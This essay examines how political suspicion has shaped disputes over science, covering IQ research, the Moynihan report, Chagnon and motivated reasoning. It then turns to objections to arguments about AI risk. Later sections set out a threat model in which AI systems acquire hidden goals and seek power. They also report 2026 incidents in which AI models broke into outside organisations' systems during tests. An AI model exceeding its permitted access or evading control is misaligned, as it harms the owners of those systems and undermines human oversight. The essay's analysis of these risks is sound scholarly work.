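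A task force of the American Psychological Association concluded in 1996 that a genetic explanation of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans had no direct support, and that nobody knew the cause. The first conclusion still holds. Most scientists in the field now attribute the gap to environment, and the rise in Dutch scores shows that environment can produce differences of that size. They have not established how much is due to schools, poverty, health, discrimination or anything else. The evidence does not support inferring from heritability among individuals that genes are a cause of the gap, an inference that Jensen presented as reasonable and Herrnstein and Murray as likely.

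### The Moynihan report

In 1965 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labour under President Lyndon Johnson, wrote a government report, *The Negro Family: The Case for National Action*. Nearly a quarter of Black babies then had unmarried mothers. Moynihan traced this to slavery, discrimination and unemployment among men, but argued that the breakdown of families had begun to sustain itself, in what he called a "tangle of pathology". His evidence was that new welfare cases had long risen and fallen with Black male unemployment, but in the early 1960s they kept rising while unemployment fell.

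The report reached the press in the summer of 1965, around the time of the riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles, and many readers took it as an official explanation of them. The psychologist William Ryan attacked the report in a 1971 book that made the phrase "blaming the victim" famous. He argued that Moynihan had mistaken an effect of poverty for its cause. Conservatives later cited the report to argue for cutting welfare, but readers who linked Moynihan with the cuts were largely wrong about his politics. The report proposed no policy, and Moynihan himself wanted jobs for Black men. A few years after the report, he helped design a guaranteed minimum income for families under President Nixon.

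Ryan's objection about cause and effect would apply no matter who had written the report, and so would an objection to its history. In the 1970s the historian Herbert Gutman reasoned that if slavery had destroyed the Black family, the damage should have been greatest soon after slavery ended. He found from censuses and other records that most Black households in those decades had two parents. This seriously weakened Moynihan's account of the origins of family breakdown, though later census research by the historian Steven Ruggles complicated Gutman's finding by showing that in 1880 Black children were already two to three times as likely as white children to be living without one or both parents.

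Moynihan was right about the trend. The share of Black babies born to unmarried mothers rose to about 70 per cent by the mid-1990s. Among white babies it rose from about 3 per cent to nearly 30, a rise that is hard to explain by anything specific to Black history.

In 1987 the sociologist William Julius Wilson called the Moynihan report prophetic. He attributed much of the change in families to the loss of factory work in cities, and complained that the attacks on Moynihan had frightened liberal scholars away from the subject for years. Many sociologists have since reached a similar view, including the contributors to a 2009 collection edited by Douglas Massey and Robert Sampson. In 2013 Sara McLanahan and two colleagues reviewed studies designed to separate the effects of a father's absence from those of whatever caused it. They found strong evidence that a father's absence makes children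 more likely to behave badly and less likely to finish high school, but weaker evidence that it lowers their test scores. These findings support part of Moynihan's argument. Sociologists still disagree about how much of the poverty family structure explains, and few now defend his language.

### Chagnon and the Yanomami

Napoleon Chagnon, an adaptationist anthropologist, spent 50 months over 23 years among the Yanomami, who live in the forests on the border between Venezuela and Brazil. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), he reported that 44 per cent of men aged 25 or over in the dozen villages he knew best had taken part in killing someone. These men had, on average, about three times as many children as men who had not. Chagnon suggested that willingness to take revenge might help a man marry and have children, and many readers saw this as evidence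 about why men everywhere are violent.

Other anthropologists soon found weaknesses in the figures. Albert, in *On Yanomami Warfare*, doubted both the measure of violence and the claim that killers had more children. Chagnon had identified killers by a purification ritual that everyone who shot an arrow into a victim had to perform, and 15 men once performed it for a single victim. The 44 per cent therefore counts men who had taken part in a killing, most of them only once, and does not measure how often the Yanomami killed.

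R. Brian Ferguson, Chagnon's main scholarly critic, pointed out that the killers were older and so had more time to have children. In Chagnon's own figures for men over 40, killers had about seven children and the others about four, which is still a difference but a much smaller one than three to one. Ferguson also objected that Chagnon had left out men who had died. If three of every ten raiders die childless and the survivors average five children, the average for all ten is only 3.5.

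He also objected that many killers were headmen, who have more wives anyway. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*, a blog post that mostly sides with Chagnon, replies that 12 of the 13 headmen had killed. If killing helps a man become a headman, removing headmen from the comparison hides part of the effect. That is a fair reply, but it depends on whether the men killed before they became headmen, which the count alone cannot show.

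Even if the pattern holds in these villages, it is not universal. *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* describes the raiding histories of 95 warriors in a society with perhaps the highest homicide rate anthropologists have recorded. The more aggressive men there had less reproductive success.

Chagnon faced different accusations in 2000. The journalist Patrick Tierney claimed in *Darkness in El Dorado* that Chagnon and the geneticist James Neel had probably set off a deadly measles epidemic in 1968 by using a dangerous vaccine to test Neel's eugenic theories. Two anthropologists who had long opposed Chagnon's sociobiology passed the charges to the American Anthropological Association in a lurid memo, which leaked to the press.

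The central charge was false. Drawing on earlier investigations and about 40 interviews, Dreger (2011) reports in *Darkness's Descent on the American Anthropological Association* that measles had broken out before the expedition arrived. Neel had brought vaccine because he knew the Yanomami were vulnerable. Dreger discloses that she became Chagnon's friend during this research, but several scientific bodies had already rejected the charges. Critics also emphasized that the Atomic Energy Commission had paid for Neel's work, but such funding was common. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the commission paid for about half of all federally funded genetic research in the United States.

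The association appointed a task force, whose chair privately called the book "just a piece of sleaze". In 2002 the task force cleared Neel but found that Chagnon's portrayal of the Yanomami had harmed them and that he had done too little to undo the harm. It also found that he had put his research before their welfare by working with a Venezuelan foundation, one of whose members had gold-mining interests. The first finding is an objection about the misuse of his work, and the second relies heavily on whom he associated with. Neither was a finding that his numbers were wrong. On misuse, Chagnon had asked a Brazilian journalist to look for official policies that relied on his work, and the journalist found none. This is only modest evidence because Chagnon chose the journalist, but the task force never formally invited him to defend himself.

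In 2005 the members of the American Anthropological Association voted by 846 to 338 to withdraw acceptance of the El Dorado Report. Only about 11 per cent of those eligible voted. The resolution, printed in the association's *AAA Rescinds Acceptance of the El Dorado Report*, condemned the procedure but expressly took no position on the merits of the charges, so the withdrawal did not vindicate Chagnon's theory or, strictly speaking, his conduct. The board followed in September, and American Anthropological Association (2005) acknowledged that the debate over ethics would probably continue.

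It did not reconcile his opponents either. *Sahlins resigns from NAS as Chagnon enters* (Savage Minds, 2013) reported that the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins resigned from the National Academy of Sciences when it elected Chagnon, whose claims about evolution and male violence he called "shallow and baseless". In *History, Explanation, and War among the Yanomami*, Ferguson (2015) complained that admirers now treated Chagnon's research as science prevailing over a political attack. He urged anthropologists to judge it scientifically, warning that they would otherwise leave the field to people who think men are born to kill. The dispute over the measles charge has ended, but anthropologists still disagree about why the Yanomami fight.

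### How well the associations predicted error

| Case | Association | Was the link real? | Main fault in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Eugenics, capitalism | Partly | None that justified rejecting it |
| Jensen and *The Bell Curve* | Eugenics, cuts to welfare | Yes | Inference from individuals to groups |
| Moynihan | Blaming the poor, cuts to welfare | Mostly not | Account of the role of slavery |
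| Chagnon | Eugenics, mining interests | Eugenics no, mining partly | Comparison of killers with other men |

The political association pointed towards a serious error in only one of the four cases, intelligence. Even there, someone who rejected everything Jensen wrote because of the Pioneer Fund would have been wrong about heritability within populations. Genetics had real links with eugenics, but its central claims were right. Moynihan's and Chagnon's work both had faults, but readers could not have found them from either man's supposed politics. For example, associating Chagnon with eugenics would not have revealed the problem concerning the ages of Yanomami killers.

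Four famous disputes cannot show how often such accusations turn out to be wrong. People remember the accusations that went badly wrong and forget the many times someone distrusted a company's study, checked it and found a fault. The four are also hard to score because each author made several claims, some of which held up better than others.

Political suspicion led to useful work in two of these cases. Kamin, who had political reasons to distrust research on IQ, searched Burt's tables and found the repeated correlation. Gutman set out to test Moynihan's historical claims and spent years studying the records of Black families. Both published evidence that their opponents could check, and Jensen accepted that Burt's figures were unusable. After August 1948, no Soviet biologist could safely challenge Lysenko's figures in this way.

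## How political identity shapes which findings people accept

Jensen gave up Burt's figures even though a political opponent had exposed them. Most people outside universities never examine such figures. They hear about scientific findings from journalists, politicians and friends. On some subjects, their politics predict fairly well whether they will believe those findings.

One explanation is identity-protective cognition, weighing evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark one's own group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, point out that this can make sense for the individual. A voter who is wrong about climate change isn't harmed by the mistake, because one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate or on policy. But a voter who disagrees about it with everyone at church or work may lose friends, and perhaps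 a job. If everybody reasons this way, a country may fail to agree on facts it needs.

Kahan and colleagues think this happens on very few subjects. For example, Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections. Pennycook (2022) also found surprisingly little partisan disagreement on a wide range of contentious scientific issues.

### Who counts as an expert

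In a study published in 2011, Kahan and two colleagues asked American adults to judge whether fictional scientists were experts. The study had 1,500 participants, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*. Each scientist had excellent credentials, such as a post at a leading university. Some participants read that the scientist considered a risk serious, while others read that the same scientist considered it slight.

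The researchers grouped people by their values. "Hierarchical individualists", who tend to be conservative, respect traditional authority and dislike interference with business. "Egalitarian communitarians", who tend to be liberal, want more equality and collective action. When the scientist described climate change as an established risk, the first group was over 70 percentage points less likely than the second to call him an expert. When he described the evidence as unsettled, the second group was over 50 points less likely than the first to call him one. His credentials were the same in both versions, so only his conclusion can explain the change.

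The study also covered the burial of nuclear waste and laws that let people carry concealed guns. According to Yale Scientific, the researchers chose these topics partly because expert reports on them already existed. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded that people are warming the climate and that deep burial of nuclear waste is safe, but had found the evidence on guns inconclusive. Participants' values also affected what they thought most experts believed, and neither group agreed with the Academy on all three topics. Hearing that most experts accept a claim will do little to persuade people who count only scientists they agree with as experts.

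### Whether skilled reasoners are more biased

The "motivated numeracy" experiment tested whether people who are good with numbers resist this tendency. Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a short maths test and then a table of invented results. Some of them saw a study of cities that had banned concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* works through an example with these numbers:

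| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban (223 out of 298) and in 84 per cent of those without one (107 out of 128), so the cities with a ban did better. A hasty reader notices that 223 is the largest number and concludes that bans increase crime. For some participants, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers showed that bans increase crime. Other participants saw the numbers as results for a skin cream.

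Of all participants, 59 per cent gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream question, people with better maths scores did better, whatever their politics. On the gun question, better maths helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. The gap between the two parties' supporters was about 25 percentage points among people who had got three maths questions right and 45 among those who had got seven right. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people who were good at maths stopped at the hasty answer if they liked it and checked the figures if they did not.

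This result became famous because it suggested that teaching people more maths could deepen political divisions. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could easily have been very small.

Later studies have mostly failed to find the motivated numeracy effect. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, argued that one early failed replication had too few participants to detect the effect, and reported a successful replication of its own. Persson and colleagues then ran a large replication with the analysis planned in advance, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). People did favour answers that suited their politics, but the pattern across levels of maths skill did not match the theory.

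Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer the complaint about samples. They preregistered their study, recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers for five topics: guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly if the answer suited their politics. Better maths skills helped people read it just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On guns, the pattern was the reverse of the original finding, as politics had a 19-point effect among the less numerate half and a 2-point effect among the more numerate half, though that difference could be due to chance. By their count, one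 independent team had previously replicated the original finding, six studies had failed to, and three had mixed results.

Recent work gives a similar picture. In *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026), 504 people in Britain rated news messages. They showed motivated reasoning on political and other topics, but on politics, being more reflective was more likely to go with less motivated reasoning than with more. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* (Yilmaz and Ståhl, 2025) describes a growing consensus that analytic thinking usually improves people's judgement of scientific claims, or at least does not make bias worse.

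Greater cognitive ability may still worsen bias on some complex topics. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that it did, although people with more ability were otherwise better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their own position. Difficulty alone is probably not enough to defend the original result, because the numbers in the gun table were hard for most people and Stagnaro and colleagues used the same ones. There is good evidence that people favour findings that suit their views, but the evidence that skilled reasoners do so more is shaky.

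### Prior beliefs that look like bias

*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined experiments in which people judged information that either favoured or opposed their side. People judged information more favourably when it suited their side, with an average correlation of 0.245, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to matter. This similarity counts against what *The nature and origins of political polarization over science* calls the "intrinsic thesis", that something special in conservatives' psychology makes them reject science.

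Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have objected that people could produce such results without wanting to protect their group. Liberals and conservatives already believe different things, partly because they have heard different evidence, and anyone should be suspicious of a report that contradicts what they have good reason to believe.

Suppose one person thinks it 90 per cent likely that people are warming the climate, and another thinks it 20 per cent likely. Neither minds which answer is true. They meet a stranger who is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a fraud, who is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, this is how likely each should think it that the stranger is an expert:

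| | The stranger says people are warming the climate | The stranger denies it |
|---|---|---|
| First person (starts at 90%) | 62% | 26% |
| Second person (starts at 20%) | 34% | 60% |

This is the same pattern as in the 2011 study of experts, though neither person here has a group to protect. The objection could also explain why analytic people are sometimes the most divided. They may have more detailed beliefs about politics, so the same news conflicts more sharply with what one side already thinks and fits better with what the other thinks.

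The objection is weaker for the gun table. Participants had to say what the figures showed, and someone who distrusts a study can still read its results correctly. A strong expectation might make a reader check less carefully, so Stagnaro and colleagues also asked participants about their prior beliefs. Participants were about 6 points more accurate when the correct answer fitted those beliefs. They were still about 8 points more accurate when it suited their politics, compared with 9.3 before the researchers allowed for prior beliefs. Surveys measure beliefs only roughly, but this suggests that political identity has some effect of its own.

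Showing people the same new evidence should bring them closer together if they disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence, but it may not if they are protecting their standing in a group. Even in the first case, politics may have determined which evidence they saw earlier, through their choice of newspapers and friends.

### Disbelief caused by a disliked remedy

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, as Campbell and Kay suggested. In their climate experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, along with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans believed the rise would be at least that large, compared with 55 per cent when it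 was free-market innovation in green technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy. In their crime experiment, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent home break-ins if the proposed response was looser gun laws.

The 33-point difference among Republicans is large, but the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Even if half of the largest sample had been Republicans, only about 47 of them would have read each version, and the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 19 points. The mention of a carbon tax may also have made Republicans think the statement came from a liberal, in which case they distrusted the source as well as disliking the remedy.

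Larger studies of climate messages have found much smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 points, and the effects hardly differed between the parties. The researchers measured attitudes to the environment, not belief in a particular forecast, so the results do not directly contradict Campbell and Kay. The effect Campbell and Kay found is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and the newer results make it doubtful that describing a different remedy would win over a third of Republicans outside the laboratory.

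### Partisan cues

Most people never compare remedies in detail. They can more easily follow a partisan cue, a signal from a party or its leaders about which position supporters should hold. In an experiment published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a strict welfare policy. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told the students which party supported the policy, they followed their own party, even if this meant that liberals backed the strict policy, but they believed they were judging the policy on its merits.

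The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy, and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Republicans moved towards whichever position they thought he held. When Trump called fear of AI a hoax, he gave his supporters a similar cue, though only polls can show how many have followed it.

There is good evidence that party cues influence people's views, but their influence has limits. In 2023 Tappin, Rand and Adam Berinsky reported an experiment on 24 policy issues in which people read an argument against their party leader's position. Learning the leader's position changed people's views but did not make them less responsive to the argument. These experiments also tested views on policies rather than scientific findings. A voter with little time may sensibly rely on a trusted party for a view on welfare,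 but a party leader has no special knowledge of whether a vaccine is safe.

Cues from party leaders probably contribute to the divide over climate change. Carpenter and Cruz write that growing American concern about it has come mainly from Democrats, while Republicans' concern has hardly changed. The leaders of the two parties have sent opposite cues for decades, but their supporters also differ in how much they dislike regulation, so it is impossible to tell from the trend how much of the divide is due to cues.

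### Two vaccines

Kahan has used two vaccines to argue that scientific questions become political because of how people first hear about them. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV in the cervix and elsewhere. In the 1990s, US government advisers recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all babies and then for older children who had missed it. Most states required it for school. Parents usually heard about it from their child's doctor, and there was little public argument.

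Merck's HPV vaccine, Gardasil, won approval in 2006, at first only for girls and women. The company lobbied states to require it for school, so many parents first heard of it as a political fight about girls, sex and the power of government. In February 2007 the Republican governor of Texas, Rick Perry, ordered that girls get the vaccine before sixth grade. Religious conservatives objected, and critics pointed out that his former chief of staff was a lobbyist for Merck. The legislature overturned the order. By 2012 only about a third of American girls aged 13 to 17 had received all three doses, while around nine in ten teenagers had been vaccinated against hepatitis B.

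The contrast supports Kahan's explanation, but the two vaccines also differed in other ways. Doctors gave most hepatitis B vaccinations to babies, whose parents had less reason to think about sex, and hepatitis B also spreads through blood. Few states required the HPV vaccine, which would have kept its uptake lower even without a political dispute.

A 2010 experiment by Kahan and other colleagues gives better evidence that people's response to an argument depends on who makes it. They attributed arguments for and against the HPV vaccine to fictional experts whose appearance and book titles suggested particular values. Participants disagreed most when each argument came from the kind of person they would expect to make it. When the researchers swapped the experts, the disagreement largely disappeared. This shows how a public fight between familiar opponents could divide parents, but not how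 much of the low uptake the fight caused.

### Guessing a scientist's politics from the topic

A scientist may give a partisan cue without meaning to. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, showed 808 Americans an extract from a newspaper article by a scientist they had invented. He warned about the risks of marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather, and proposed no policy. The researchers introduced him as a public health expert for marijuana and flu, and as a meteorologist for the other two, so the fairest comparisons are within each pair:

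| Comparison | His perceived ideology (5-point scale) | His credibility (8-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana instead of flu | 0.46 points more conservative | 0.56 points lower |
| Climate instead of severe weather | 0.24 points more liberal | 0.08 points lower, possibly by chance |

Most readers still placed him near the political centre, so these are modest shifts, but one short extract was enough to produce them.

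Across the whole sample, his perceived politics did not explain why his credibility fell. This is partly because liberals and conservatives reacted in opposite ways. Liberals thought he was about one point more conservative when he warned about marijuana instead of flu. The researchers estimated that this impression lowered his credibility among liberals by 0.40 points, while a similar impression raised it among conservatives by 0.22. When he warned about climate change, the impression that he was liberal lowered his credibility among conservatives by about 0.23 but did not raise it among liberals.

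The evidence is stronger for the first step, from topic to politics, because the researchers assigned topics at random. They could not randomly assign readers' impressions of his politics, so a marijuana user who disliked the warning might have distrusted him first and then decided he was a conservative.

Guesses about scientists' politics are often right. Kaurov, Cologna and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science*, found that Republicans received around 40 per cent of political donations from American college and university employees between 1984 and 2000, but less than 10 per cent by 2021. They attribute the change mostly to the Republican Party's growing hostility to science. Donors are more political than other scientists, but in a 2009 survey of scientists, only 6 per cent called themselves Republicans and 55 per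 cent Democrats. How much scientists' politics should lower anyone's belief in a finding depends on whether they would have reported it even if it were false.

### How researchers respond to political attacks

Politics can also affect which findings exist. In July 2003 a Republican congressman, Patrick Toomey, proposed cancelling five research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October, a congressional aide mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and withdrew no money.

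For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the 162 scientists whose grants had come under attack, then invited all 162 to take a survey, which 82 completed. Of these, 51 per cent said they had since removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 17 per cent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7 per cent had redesigned studies to make them seem less controversial, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. Four changed jobs, including one who left academic research.

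Some scientists were defiant. About a tenth said they felt proud to find their name on the list, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But even those who said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the research later censored themselves.

Kempner had no comparison group of scientists who had escaped the attack, and those it had affected most may have been more willing to answer the survey. If nobody who ignored the survey had changed any wording, the share who did would fall from 51 per cent of respondents to about 26 per cent of everyone on the lists. That would still be a large response to an attack in which nobody lost a grant. It is also hard to tell how much knowledge was lost. Most of the scientists who changed their wording considered the change cosmetic, since they went on to do the same research. Others said such changes made new work harder to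 find in the NIH's database, and one said that following the advice of NIH staff could mean "doing a different project".

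## Objections to AI risk arguments that point to who makes them

Critics of AI safety guess people's politics from their warnings about AI, much as newspaper readers guess a scientist's politics from the danger he warns about. Some see the people who warn about AI as heirs of the eugenicists, working for billionaires. Others see them as woke globalists who want to strangle American industry.

These charges are about people, so it takes some work to tell which also bear on the argument. In brief, the argument has five premises: (1) companies have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan; (2) some of these systems will surpass people at work that brings power; (3) training can give them unintended goals that nobody can reliably detect; (4) some will seek power, and people will fail to stop them; and (5) losing control permanently would be a catastrophe.

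### Descent from eugenics

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on why companies want to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any intellectual task. They traced the ambition to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Longtermists think that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that the values behind the race to build such systems come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

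Gebru and Torres have evidence for the link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) adds that the movements share many members, that leading figures have made discriminatory remarks or supported Charles Murray, the co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and that the whole community values IQ highly. Gebru and Torres do not accuse everyone in the field. According to Globaia's simplified version of their paper for general readers, many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideas.

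Gebru and Torres argue that the inherited values still do damage, so their paper is more than a case of the genetic fallacy. In their view, people who expect a superior intelligence to bring utopia neglect the harm that present systems do to marginalized groups, and companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for that harm. They also object that nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody has defined what it is for.

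The strength of that last objection does not depend on the history of eugenics. The objection also supports the AI risk argument, because part of premise 3 is that tests are inadequate.

The history bears mainly on premise 5. Some longtermists think the worst thing about human extinction would be the loss of trillions of future lives. Rejecting that view, whether because of its origins or on its merits, removes one reason for calling the loss of control a catastrophe, but the death or permanent subjection of eight billion living people would be reason enough. Premise 2 covers only work such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. A system could beat people at all of these even if intelligence is not a single quantity, so the premise is less vulnerable than the community's interest in IQ may make it look.

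In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan defends effective altruists but thinks the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should vote. This makes it hard to use their intellectual ancestry against the AI risk argument, because if they share it, it cannot show which of them is right about the danger.

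Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is factual. People who believe AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they care about the distant future. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

### Bostrom's email

In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to make the AI risk argument famous, published an email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996. The Daily Beast reported that he had used a racial slur in it and written that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people. Vice linked the email to longtermism and to Bostrom's later concern about "dysgenic pressures", forces that might worsen a population's inherited traits.

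In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom said he had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He repudiated the email and attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal schooling, nutrition and health care, but left it to others to debate whether genes also play a role. He said he did not support eugenics as most people understand the word, though he favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and some enhancements. Oxford University ended an investigation that August and told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

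A critic can fairly say that the apology left the question about genes open, and someone who had accepted a probability of catastrophe on Bostrom's word might now trust his judgement less. But nobody needs his word for premises 1 and 3, which describe what companies are doing and what their methods can detect, and the email is not evidence about whether an AI system would seek power. Others with quite different careers have reached similar conclusions. One is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 so that he could criticize the industry freely.

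### Warnings as marketing

A more common suspicion is that AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise. A writer for Quartz thought an essay on AI's dangers by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also read as "a positioning statement". Anthropic has since given the suspicion some support. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, before selling shares to the public in November 2026, the company told investors that each version of its model Claude can help build the next, in a "virtuous cycle" that could give it an advantage over competitors. Anthropic has also warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, might make people more likely to lose control of AI.

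This motive explains premise 2 better than premise 3, because investors like to hear that Claude will soon outperform scientists but have much less reason to like hearing that its makers cannot tell what goals it has. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. Anthropic differs because it sells itself as the careful company, and carefulness is worth more if the product is dangerous. A suspicious reader should therefore also discount what it says about premise 3, though less than what it says about premise 2.

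Nobody has shown that warnings about AI risk bring in money. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, while public alarm also grew. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both.

### Distraction from present harms

Many critics of the industry say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. *Nature* argued this in a 2023 editorial, and Gebru sees the talk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of the argument in which such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to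 make laws for systems that do not exist yet.

This is a misuse objection, because all five premises could be true even if the talk has these effects. It is also a causal claim, which researchers have begun to test.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All of them then rated several dangers. The headlines about catastrophe did affect people, raising their ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These were the same headlines' effects on ratings of present harms, compared with no headlines:

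| What participants rated | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause present harms (5-point scale) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| How likely the harms are (10-point scale) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| How serious they would be (10-point scale) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. Only the fall of 0.42 points looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed their significance threshold. It did not reappear in June, when they had more participants and each rated more statements. Every group also thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

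According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open how talk of AI risk affects political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Critics mostly have these effects in mind. The survey results may not carry over to them, because a respondent can raise every rating at once, while a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days.

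Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence about politicians. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite a 2023 analysis that found that searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organizations working on it still received funding. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check Newsom's decisions on the bills in public records.

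These examples cannot show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction; Newsom, for instance, might have signed more bills. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs between addressing present harms and preventing a catastrophe, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent one. The evidence so far suggests that talk of catastrophe does not make ordinary people care less about present harms, but its effect on governments is unknown.

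### September 2026

The American right began to take up the subject seriously in September 2026, after incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a security test, two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations after a mistake in setting up a test gave them internet access, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

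On the night of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had worked at both companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," because he expected readers to dismiss his warning as one.

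Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, though he thought the risk from current models was low. A company would be unlikely to advertise itself this way, so his answer counts against the marketing theory, but it is much weaker evidence that his forecast is right. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) notes that the figure is Hubinger's personal estimate and that many other researchers put the risk far lower or at zero.

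Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He cited early signs of self-improving AI and the Hugging Face incident. His plan included giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow down, while the investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives.

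The next day, on a visit to Ireland, President Trump called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force. On 14 September he published his six posts comparing the warnings to the "Global Warming Scam". RTL Today reported that he accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

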